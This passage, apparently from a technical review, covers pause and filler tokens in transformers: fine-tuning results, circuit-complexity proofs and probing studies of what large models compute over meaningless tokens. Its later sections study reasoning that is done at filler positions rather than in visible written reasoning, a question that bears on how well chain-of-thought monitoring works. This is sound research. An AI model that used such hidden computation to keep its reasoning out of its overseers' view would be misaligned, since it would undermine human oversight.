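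The model rarely pauses after fragments such as "didn" or "isn", whose continuation is obvious. It pauses longest after plural nouns such as "students" and "devices", where the sentence can continue in many ways. But like Graves's network on Wikipedia text, it doesn't slow down for strings of digits, so it may have learned where more computation is likely to help. Pausing less doesn't save computation, because the program always inserts all the pauses and only the choice of output varies.

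Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, propose a different reason why an extra token might help. A token's vectors normally both predict the next token and store information that later tokens will need, and training for one purpose can interfere with the other. In their design, the model uses an added token after each input token to make the prediction, and uses the input token's vectors as memory. The model discards the added token's vectors 64 tokens later.

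They trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, including a control that performs as many operations as the new design but has the added token do both jobs. For the largest model, the loss on new text of the same kind as the training data was 2.458 without added tokens, 2.410 for the control and 2.390 for the new design. The control therefore achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement through extra computation alone. On text from other sources it achieved only about a third, so separating the two jobs mattered more there.

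Another control kept all the added vectors permanently, which nearly doubled the memory needed, but it still did worse than the new design. Neither more storage nor more computation can explain the advantage of separating the roles, so some of the benefit of an added token seems to come from the separation itself.

### Where to put the pauses

If pauses help the model with difficult tokens, they should go just before those tokens. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) inserts them during training where the model's confidence is lowest. Galashov and colleagues object that low confidence doesn't distinguish tokens that more computation would make predictable from tokens that nobody could predict. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) instead puts a pause after every paragraph of a long text, to help the model spread its attention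 across the whole text.

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several placements of pause tokens when fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Each version had the same number of pauses. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Pauses in fine-tuning | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| After the question | 50.5 | 66.6 |
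| At random in the answer | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before tokens the model finds unlikely | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| The same, with the model also learning to predict the pauses | 51.3 | 64.9 |

Only pauses between steps improved both scores, and only when the model did not have to predict them. Kim and colleagues also found gains in five other models, whose average maths scores were 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But these averages give a lot of weight to small tests. For Qwen3-1.7B, 2 of the 2.5 points come from AMC23, a competition test on which the model solved 15 of 40 problems instead of 11.

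The researchers attribute these gains mostly to training, not to computation at test time. The best evidence is an experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The model wrote its answers without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when calculating how to change its weights. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 0.4 points for a larger one. These gains are small, but extra computation at test time can't have produced them.

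One proposed explanation is that pause tokens help a model retain what it has already learned. A small transformer first learned one set of number sequences and then another. Its loss on the first set rose to about 6 when the second stage had no pauses, but to only about 1.5 when that stage had a pause after every number. It learned the new sequences equally well either way. The new learning may have become partly tied to contexts with pauses, and so changed the model's behaviour less in contexts without them.

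Their other explanation is closer to preparation for later output. The model normally uses the vector at the full stop ending a reasoning step to predict the first word of the next step. If a pause follows instead, the vector isn't needed for that prediction and can hold information useful later. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on artificial maths problems and trained linear probes on this vector. With pauses, the probes identified the current step's result correctly 28.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. For the next step's result, the figures were 10.4% and 6.2%.

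The vector thus contains somewhat more information about what comes next, but still very little, since the probe is right only one time in ten. The next result is also only an intermediate value in a fixed calculation. Kim and colleagues did not alter this information to see whether the model's later steps changed, so it isn't clear that the model uses it.

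## Do pause tokens add steps in sequence or only work in parallel?

If a model with 24 layers gets ten pause tokens after a 100-token question, each layer computes 110 vectors instead of 100, but the longest chain of dependent operations is still 24 layers. A vector in layer 12 is computed only from layer 11 vectors at its own position and earlier ones, so information has to move up a layer whenever it moves to a later token. The second pause token can't use the first one's layer 24 output, because there is no higher layer to read it and the vector that enters the second token's first layer is always the same.

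Ten written reasoning tokens allow a much longer chain. The model needs a full pass through its 24 layers to choose the first token, which then enters the first layer of the next pass. The longest chain is 11 × 24 = 264 layers, including the pass that produces the answer. Goyal and colleagues give the depth as roughly M·L for M written tokens and L layers. Written tokens take more time than pauses because each pass has to wait for the one before, while the hardware can process all ten pauses at once.

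Pauses do add a tiny amount of depth when depth is counted in single operations instead of layers, because attention has to sum over more positions. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula, making the text 10% longer adds about one to Gemma 3 1B's depth of several thousand.

### Many independent comparisons

Width helps when a task splits into many small, independent computations. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question in which the model compares every choice with every piece of evidence and then picks the best-supported choice. Four choices and six pieces of evidence require 24 comparisons, but the input has only ten tokens if each choice and each piece of evidence takes up one token.

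Their theorem is about two-layer transformers and tasks that apply N independent operations to pairs of input tokens and then combine the results in one step. It assumes that each vector can hold one token's worth of information and that each position can perform one such operation per layer. It also assumes that the attention weights can specify up to K different pairs, where K depends on the number of parameters and is much larger than the number of input tokens. Without pauses, the model can then do the task only if N is no larger than the number of input tokens. With enough pauses to make up the difference, it can do the task for any N up to K. The multiple-choice example needs 14 pauses.

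The argument is that a model's weights may encode many more operations than a short input has positions for. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends heavily on its assumptions, and the assumption that a vector can hold only one result is easy to doubt. If a vector could hold three, ten tokens could make the 24 comparisons in three successive layers without any pauses. Goyal's larger model has vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it may well have room for this. The theorem shows how pauses could help, but not that a deep model needs them for any particular task.

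Pauses also get around the restriction that a token in most language models can attend only to earlier ones. Only the last token of a question has access to all of it, but every pause added after the question has that access too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that enough padding, meaning blank tokens after the input, removes the restriction entirely. For a model with 24 layers and a 100-token input, their method adds 24 blocks of 100 blank tokens, and each block uses the results of the one before to compute one layer of a model without the restriction. These 2,400 blanks add no layers to the original model. But this advantage can't explain the gains in Goyal's fine-tuning experiments, because the question tokens there could already attend in both directions.

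### Circuits with a fixed number of levels

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to find out which problems extra width can solve. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates arranged in levels, where each gate combines bits from earlier levels. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for every input length n. The comparison depends on how fast these circuits grow as n increases.

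Two classes of problems come up repeatedly:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with the same number of levels for every n. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A single AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.

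Parity belongs to TC⁰ but not to AC⁰. Two levels of threshold gates can compute it, using the same counting method that would let a recurrent network find the parity of 64 bits in two updates. London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, cite Johan Håstad's proof that without threshold gates, the number of gates in a three-level circuit must grow exponentially with the square root of n, the number of input bits.

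Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved it, that some problems need more levels as the input grows and so lie outside TC⁰. Examples include deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, as in Chen's graph task, and working out the result of a long series of rearrangements, as with the swaps in *PAR*.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside TC⁰, and Pfau and colleagues explain why filler tokens don't change this. A threshold circuit with a fixed number of levels and polynomially many gates can imitate any such transformer. Suppose the circuit needs m³ gates for m tokens, and an input of n tokens comes with n² fillers. The number of gates then grows from n³ to about n⁶, which is still a fixed power of n, and the number of levels stays the same. The argument doesn't apply to written reasoning, because each written token adds another pass.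 With polynomially many written tokens, a transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### One token for every combination

Filler tokens may still help with problems inside TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues describe the likely candidates using quantifiers, phrases such as "there is a number" or "for every number". The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, which takes three nested quantifiers, one for each number. A layer of attention compares tokens only in pairs, so a transformer without fillers may be unable to solve problems with more than two nested quantifiers. With k quantifiers and n numbers, nᵏ fillers are enough to give every combination its own token.

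Merrill and Sabharwal turned this idea into a proof. For example, a model might be given a list of ten numbers, at positions 0 to 9, a statement about three of them, and 1,000 blank tokens. Token 347 represents the combination of positions 3, 4 and 7. At that token, the model computes these positions from the token's place in the sequence, fetches the three numbers through attention and checks whether the statement is true of them.

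The model then evaluates the quantifiers. To decide whether a suitable third number exists for positions 3 and 4, it averages the results of tokens 340 to 349, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the average is above zero, a suitable number exists. For a statement about all possible third numbers, the average would have to be 1, and for a statement about most of them, it would have to be more than a half. The number of layers needed depends on how deeply the statement is nested, not on the length of the list.

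Statements built this way, with "most" as one of the quantifiers, can define every problem in TC⁰. A transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The construction in the proof isn't designed to minimize the number of tokens. The pairwise method for 3SUM, for example, needs only one token for each pair.

### Pause tokens as gates

London and Kanade reached the same class more literally, by giving every gate and every wire of a circuit its own pause token. The circuit (a AND b) OR c, for example, has two gates with two incoming wires each, so it needs six pause tokens after the three input bits. Transformers normally add a position code to each token's vector to mark its place in the sequence. In their construction, the code also specifies which other tokens to attend to, so the position codes contain the circuit's wiring diagram.

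In the first layer, the AND gate's two wires copy a and b. In the second, the AND gate collects these bits and outputs 1 if both are 1. In the third, the OR gate's wires copy c and the AND gate's output, and in the fourth, the OR gate produces the answer. Each level of the circuit takes two layers. A circuit with a thousand gates side by side would need many more pauses but no more layers.

The kind of circuit a transformer can imitate depends on how precisely the transformer stores numbers. Attention computes the average of a gate's inputs. To detect whether at least 501 of 1,000 inputs are 1, the model has to distinguish 0.501 from 0.500, and this difference shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If the number of bits per stored value grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can still distinguish such averages, and with polynomially many pauses it can compute exactly the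 functions in TC⁰. If the number of bits is constant, the model can still detect whether any input is 1, which is enough for AND and OR gates but not for counting, so polynomially many pauses give it exactly AC⁰.

Proofs about transformers often depend on small details of the model, but Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the results for padded transformers are unusually robust. They hold for ordinary attention and for the simplified version common in proofs. They also hold for narrow and wide vectors, as long as each vector has enough bits in total to tell the positions apart. They do depend on the number of layers and on whether precision grows with the input.

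### Are the pauses necessary?

A transformer with pauses can solve everything in these classes. London and Kanade proved that a transformer without pauses can't, but only for models with constant precision. A circuit with at most nᵏ gates, for some fixed k, can imitate any such model without pauses, and AC⁰ contains problems that need more gates than that. So at constant precision, polynomially many pauses let transformers solve more problems.

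This proof allows completely different weights for every input length. If one simple program has to generate the weights for all lengths, which is more realistic, the proof compares only models with a given number of layers and needs far more pauses. Their number grows like

$$2^{(\log n)^c}$$

for some constant c. With c = 2, logarithms to base 2 and an input of 1,024 tokens, this comes to 2¹⁰⁰.

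Nobody has proved a gap between transformers with and without pause tokens when precision grows with the input, because a proof would require showing that some problems in TC⁰ need very large circuits, which is a long-standing open problem. Growing precision is the more relevant case for most models. London and Kanade note that 32-bit numbers are almost always precise enough to count as growing precision at realistic input lengths, while constant precision describes models compressed to a few bits per number. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding can't solve everything in either class, and note that nobody knows how much padding a particular problem needs.

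London and Kanade proved that polynomially many pause tokens can't always make up for having fewer layers, at least in transformers with constant precision. For any number of layers, some larger number lets these transformers solve additional problems, even if both versions may use polynomially many pauses.

### Parity in two layers

London and Kanade also trained small two-layer transformers on parity, with a separate training run for each length from 20 to 300 bits. None did better than guessing when scored only on the final answer during training, so the researchers added hints. The version with pauses had one pause per bit. The model had to predict at the first pause whether the string contained at least one 1, at the second whether it contained at least two, and so on. The correct answers are the outputs of the threshold gates in the two-level circuit for parity.

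Without pauses, only the last token can attend to the whole string, so the other tokens can't make these predictions. London and Kanade instead gave this version a hint at each token, the parity of the bits up to that point. Its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. A third version had no pauses but received the threshold hints, and its tokens could attend in both directions. It was nearly perfect up to 200 bits. The version with pauses did better still.

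Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many positions with access to the whole string. London and Kanade suspect that separate positions for intermediate results also simplify the attention patterns. The comparison is a little unfair to the version whose accuracy fell to chance, because its hints describe a sequential method that doesn't suit a two-layer model, while the hints for the pauses specify which gate each one should simulate. Training can evidently teach a model a parallel solution that someone has already worked out, but the model might not find one by itself.

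### Looking ahead in parallel

A search usually works in sequence. A chess program tries a move, examines the resulting position and uses what it finds to decide what to try next. Pause tokens can't make such a search longer, because each decision depends on the one before. They also couldn't extend a single rollout like those in Jensen and colleagues' maze network, where each imagined action starts where the last one ended.

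A short search can work differently. Suppose a player wants to know whether they can force a win within two of their own moves. They are asking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins. This statement has three nested quantifiers, so Merrill and Sabharwal's method applies to it, with one blank token for each combination of move, reply and second move. If there are two options at each stage, eight tokens are enough:

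| First move | Reply | Does second move 1 win? | Does second move 2 win? | Can the player win after this reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | Yes | No | Yes |
| A | y | No | No | No |
| B | x | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | y | Yes | No | Yes |

Each token first works out the position after its three moves and checks whether it is a win. The model then combines the results in three rounds of attention. Round one finds the replies that can be answered with a winning move. Round two finds the initial moves for which every reply can be answered this way, and round three checks whether any such initial move exists. Only B qualifies, so the model should play B.

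This is lookahead in the strict sense, because the consequences of possible future moves determine the present one. The model uses the tokens to examine all the combinations at the same time, so a model that gains no depth from pauses could still use them to look ahead.

The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly as the search gets longer. With 30 options at each stage, the model would need 27,000 tokens, and looking ahead by one more reply and one more move would take 24.3 million. Polynomially many pauses are enough for a search of any fixed length, but not for one that gets longer as the problem grows. The conditional result on Markov decision processes suggests that general planning problems need a search that grows in this way, since a transformer with polynomially many pauses can still compute only what low-depth circuits can.

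Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve many problems that seem to lie outside TC⁰ if it combines polynomial padding with a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the input length. One such problem is determining whether a path leads from one point to another. A simple method is to double the length of the known paths at each loop by checking every possible midpoint between two points. For 1,024 points, this takes ten loops to cover paths of any length, whereas following one link per loop might take 1,023.

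Once the model knows which neighbouring points can still reach the goal, it can choose its next move. The extra width has cut the number of loops by a factor of about a hundred, but the loops are still necessary if the usual conjectures hold. The model also needs a lot of width, because there are over a billion combinations of start, midpoint and end. The construction Merrill and Sabharwal rely on uses padding that grows with the cube of the input length.

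If a trained model used pauses to compare plans in parallel, the number of useful pauses should rise with the number of options. Making the plans longer without adding options should require more layers or loops. One could also look for representations of individual candidates at the pauses. In the example, changing the stored result for "B, y, second move 1" from a win to a loss should make the model stop choosing B. Better overall accuracy would not distinguish this kind of lookahead from the multiple-choice comparisons in Goyal's theorem, which involve no future states.

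### From theorems to trained models

London and Kanade stress that their theorems don't show whether training can find the necessary weights, and even their small models needed hints to learn parity.

The constructions also assume conditions that trained models may not meet. In London and Kanade's proof, the position codes contain the wiring for one particular circuit. A language model has to use the same position codes for every question, so it would have to compute from the question what each pause token should do. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only one set of weights for inputs of every length, but its attention has to pick out exact positions. They note that a trained model can approximate this at a given length, but that the approximation breaks down on longer inputs.

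The amount of padding also differs. For a statement about three positions in a 100-token question, using one token per combination would take a million blank tokens, while Goyal and colleagues used 10 or 50. The gains in their experiments probably came from something much more limited than checking every combination.

Circuit classes also describe how circuits scale as inputs grow indefinitely, so they impose no limit at any single input length. Every problem with at most 100 input bits is in AC⁰, for example, because a large enough table can list all the answers. We therefore can't use the theorems to determine whether a particular 24-layer model has enough layers for a particular puzzle, or whether ten pauses would help it.

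For language models, Pfau and colleagues reduce the matter to two empirical questions: how often ordinary language involves problems that split into parallel parts, and whether ordinary text gives a model enough examples of how to split them.

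## What do large language models compute over meaningless filler tokens?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put meaningless tokens before the answers of a large model that had not been trained to use them. They wanted to learn why a chain of thought improves answers. If the improvement came only from the extra computation, dots should work as well as written reasoning. The same test can also help show whether ordinary text teaches a model to compute over meaningless tokens.

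The team, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model questions from eight multiple-choice tests. They replaced the model's written reasoning with a row of ellipses, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought for the same question. The ellipses never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on two tests, perhaps because such text was rare in the model's training data. The most informative test is AQuA, a set of algebra problems, because written reasoning raised accuracy there from 28% to 43%. On the other tests, written reasoning added less than five points or lowered accuracy, so there was little improvement for the ellipses to reproduce. Pfau and colleagues warned a year later that such results could not settle what larger models would do.

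Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, then reported in two online posts (2025 and 2026) that newer models benefit from filler tokens. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), he found gains in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro and in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, none of which had special training with filler. On questions that require linking three facts, 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question also helped, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026). But the weights of these models are secret, so outside researchers can't examine what happens at the filler tokens.

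### Four tasks with known intermediate values

Brauer and colleagues therefore turned to two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about one trillion). They chose tasks that require the model to find at least one value that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer immediately and five solved examples with filler between question and answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent without filler and with the best filler reported for each model.

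| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of an unnamed word | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | Described below | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

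For the one-fact task, the researchers kept only facts that the model could usually recall when asked directly. So its many failures without filler came from having to recall a fact and add to it in a single pass, not from lacking the fact.

In the system of equations, the prompt defines several variables with made-up names, such as *bec* = 50 and *cad* = 2*bec* − 21, and then asks for something like 2*cad* − 29. The model has to work out 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and ignore irrelevant definitions. Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version because it rarely solved the original.

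Picking the best filler slightly exaggerates the gains, but every length of filler clearly improved results on the equations. The overall gain on two-fact addition was small even though counting tokens turned 9% of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right, so they must also have turned many right answers wrong.

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the one-fact task, while accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. On all tasks, accuracy rose with the length of the filler, levelled off and eventually fell. Filler placed before the question had no effect. The effect isn't universal among large models, since Alibaba's Qwen 3 480B improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition.

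Filler tokens also helped Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Filler also helped when the model produced it itself. It got 39.2% of the equations right with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. These last figures exclude the 29% of attempts in which the model did not follow the required format, and the problems in those attempts may not have been typical.

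### Where the intermediate values appear

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. This method reads an intermediate layer's state as if it were the final layer's. They checked how often the most probable number was one of the values the model needed.

In the two-fact addition problems that DeepSeek solved with ten filler dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", which introduces the dots, in layer 50 of about 60, where it was the top number in 79% of examples. The second was easiest to read at one of the dots, in layer 51 (58%), and the sum at the answer position, in layer 59 (88.5%). Without filler, the model had to do everything at the end of the prompt, where the two atomic numbers were only weakly readable.

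The model processes the dots in parallel. The two atomic numbers appear in different positions at almost the same depth, and only their sum appears deeper in the network. The model therefore seems to look up both numbers at the same time and then add them, which extra width makes possible.

On problems that DeepSeek got wrong, the two atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was mostly missing. The missing sum is unsurprising, since a model that had found it would probably have answered correctly. But the presence of both atomic numbers suggests that the model usually failed at the addition rather than at recalling the facts.

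The equations give the clearest evidence that the filler positions hold more than a copy of the question. For each problem that DeepSeek solved, Brauer and colleagues combined the readings from all filler positions in the second half of the layers into one ranked list of numbers. The table shows how often each value ranked in the top two and includes the numbers from the example above.

| Value | In the example | Among the top two (%) |
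|---|---|---|
| Given number | 50 | 2 |
| First product | 100 | 11 |
| Value of the variable in the question | 79 | 82 |
| Second product | 158 | 61 |
| Answer | 129 | 22 |

The given number is the only one of the five that appears in the prompt, and it is the hardest to find. When the researchers compared each problem with the list from a different problem, the matches almost disappeared.

Brauer and colleagues also compared solving the equations without filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning. Without filler, all the values form at the answer position, from the given number in earlier layers to the answer in later ones. With dots, the values form in the same order across layers but are spread over the dots. With written reasoning, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it down. The computation over the dots therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single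 pass, spread over more positions, than like a hidden written derivation. They caution that this is a visual comparison of averages on one task and doesn't prove the algorithms are different.

The result fits the earlier argument that such tokens add width and almost no depth. One possible reason width helps even with a chain of dependent steps is that every dot, like a pause token after a question, has access to the whole question. Many positions could then find the right definition and compute the same values, and the answer position could draw on all of them. Nobody has tested this explanation.

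### Moving stored states between problems

Attention measurements suggest that much of the information about the question reaches the answer position through the filler. In DeepSeek, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8% without filler, and most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, attention to the question falls to 3–4% in the same layer. The answer position gives 13% of its attention to the filler when there are 10 dots and 18% when there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to each other.

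Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the model's answer depends on the information stored at the dots. They ran the model on two similar problems, then replaced vectors in one run with those from the other, the donor. They replaced only the vectors stored at the filler positions, which later tokens access through attention.

For example, one prompt in a pair might contain a question about Mozart's age at death (35) plus 96, and the other the same question about the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (42). After the transplant, the model's input still contains the Mozart question, but the activations at the dots come from the Kierkegaard prompt. If the model takes the age from those activations, its answer should shift from 131 towards 138.

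With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of 500 pairs, and in 22% of the pairs in which the donor run had been right and the other run wrong. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of 409 pairs, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6% of them, and more often the transplant disrupted the calculation.

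Brauer and colleagues ran a more precise version using two-fact addition with 50 dots. They paired problems that shared one atomic number and differed in the other. They then copied either all 53 filler positions, only those where the logit lens showed the number that differed, or only the remaining ones.

| Number that differs | Positions copied | Places gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given (%) |
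|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4 |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4 |
| First | 41 others | 12 | 0.0 |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8 |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1 |
| Second | 37 others | 12 | 0.2 |

Nearly the whole effect comes from a few positions, the same ones where the logit lens finds the number. This is good evidence that the dots carry information about the particular problem and that the answer depends on it, because simply having more tokens could not favour one specific wrong answer.

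Outright changes are rare, though. One likely reason is that the model can still attend to the original question from the answer position and retrieve the original fact. The copied states may also contain more than the number, such as the element's name, so the experiment does not prove that the model reads the number itself.

The transplants also don't show that this information causes the improvement. The model might be doing at the dots what it would otherwise have done at the answer position. One could test this by erasing the intermediate values at the dots on problems that the model solves only with filler. If the improvement depends on those values, the model should fail again, and erasing them should matter less on problems that it can also solve without filler.

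### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on two main tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. For ten of the models, the researchers could write the start of the answer, so the model could not reason in words before answering. The table shows these ten models' accuracy in per cent on 1,000 problems per task.

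| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
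| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Differences of two or three points could be chance. The larger ones show that a model can benefit from filler on one task and not on another. Filler seems to help little with problems far beyond a model's ability, since no model that started below 30% on nested arithmetic clearly improved. But starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nine points on that task, while DeepSeek V3.2, which started slightly higher, gained nothing.

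Baherwani and colleagues report a largest improvement of 13 points across their experiments. That figure excludes an apparent gain of 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. The model's interface does not let users write the start of its answer, and when asked to count first, it wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the few that remained probably came from easier problems. They tested Opus 4.5 both ways, and its accuracy was 67.4% when they discarded outputs containing reasoning but 57 to 58% when they prevented the reasoning, so selection alone can add about ten points.

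The interfaces for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have the same restriction. GPT-5.2's scores with and without filler differed by no more than three points on either task. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplication problems without filler, so these tasks are too easy to show whether it benefits from filler.

The kind of filler also matters. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, names of animals and random tokens. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication without solved examples in the prompt, 100 filler tokens raised its accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between kinds. With ten solved examples, the average was about the same, but the standard deviation fell to 1.2 points. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples were among the best with five or ten. Lanham and colleagues' prompts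 included no solved examples with dots, which may have contributed to their negative result.

For Claude Opus 4.5, nearly every kind of filler helped, and counting helped most. Mentioning the filler in the instructions made no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from a hint to think harder.

Some large effects of filler tokens have nothing to do with calculation. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, putting names of animals or fruits before the answer cut its accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero, because the model produced long texts instead of short answers. Another filler might improve results by keeping the model in the required format.

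Baherwani and colleagues then examined the internal states of Qwen3-235B on a third task, counting the variables in code, where animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. They copied the states at all the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. This recovered over 90% of the difference at any tested layer up to layer 30, about half at layer 50, and none from layer 70 on.

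We learn little from the success in the earliest layers, because copying states there is almost the same as swapping the words. The decline is more informative because it suggests that by layer 70 the rest of the network has already received whatever information it uses from the filler.

A linear probe at layer 75 could also predict the right answer from the average state of the animal names 70% of the time, compared with 55% for Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The filler states therefore contain information about the answer, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

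### Gains that need no access to the question

If filler helps because the model uses those tokens to work on the problem, they must be able to attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked this attention in Qwen3-235B on multiplication. Without solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% with no filler and 60.9% with counting tokens. It was still 60.7% when the researchers stopped the counting tokens from attending to anything before them. In another set of runs, accuracy was 41.8% with no filler, 47.2% with counting tokens and 48.8% with their attention blocked.

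The blocked tokens carry no information about the two numbers to be multiplied, so this gain must be a side effect of adding tokens. Extra tokens take some attention away from the rest of the prompt, add the same material to every answer, and move the answer to a later position. Any of these changes might explain the gain.

A similar test, which also works on closed models, is to put the filler before the question. Filler tokens there can't attend to the question, but they can still cause all these side effects. For Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 points on nested arithmetic. Repeating it before the question raised accuracy by 1.6 points on multiplication and lowered it by 1.6 points on nested arithmetic.

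The comparison is imperfect because filler directly before the answer may also affect the model's output format or the attention at the answer position in ways that earlier filler doesn't. Still, most of Claude's gain seems to depend on filler that can attend to the question. The same is true of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, where filler before the question had no effect. The transplants in those tasks also provide direct evidence of problem-specific content. The evidence points the other way for Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication.

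In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted long rows of symbols such as slashes between the instructions and the question. Because the symbols come before the question, the model can't use them to work on it, so any benefit must be a side effect. The study tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain there is fewer than two problems.

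Their explanation starts with attention. Slashes get little of it individually, but a long row of them reduces what is left for the real words. If $a$ is the result of attention for some word without the slashes, the new result is roughly

$$a_{\text{new}} = \lambda a + b$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that the original words keep and $b$ is what the slashes add. If the slashes take 10% of the attention, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and $b$ is one tenth of the vector that represents a slash. All the slashes have nearly the same vector, so they shift every word in nearly the same direction.

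The result then enters the feedforward network in the first layer. Shi and colleagues found that after the shift, fewer of this network's internal values, called activations, were close to zero and more were large. They suspect that this helps because digits, operators and connecting words, which matter most in mathematics, normally have more activations near zero than other tokens.

To test the idea, they removed the slashes and changed the activations directly, moving those near zero further from it by random amounts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

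| Model and test | Unchanged | With meaningless tokens | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Changing the activations adds no tokens and therefore no positions to compute in, so an improvement of this size doesn't require extra computation steps. But two methods can produce similar gains for different reasons, and these gains are close to the noise. The unchanged Llama model solved 41.8% of MATH-500 in Shi and colleagues' first comparison and 43.0% in this one. That 1.2-point difference is larger than the 0.3 points that the slashes added in the first comparison. The researchers also report that the benefit of slashes depends heavily on how many there are and where they are placed.

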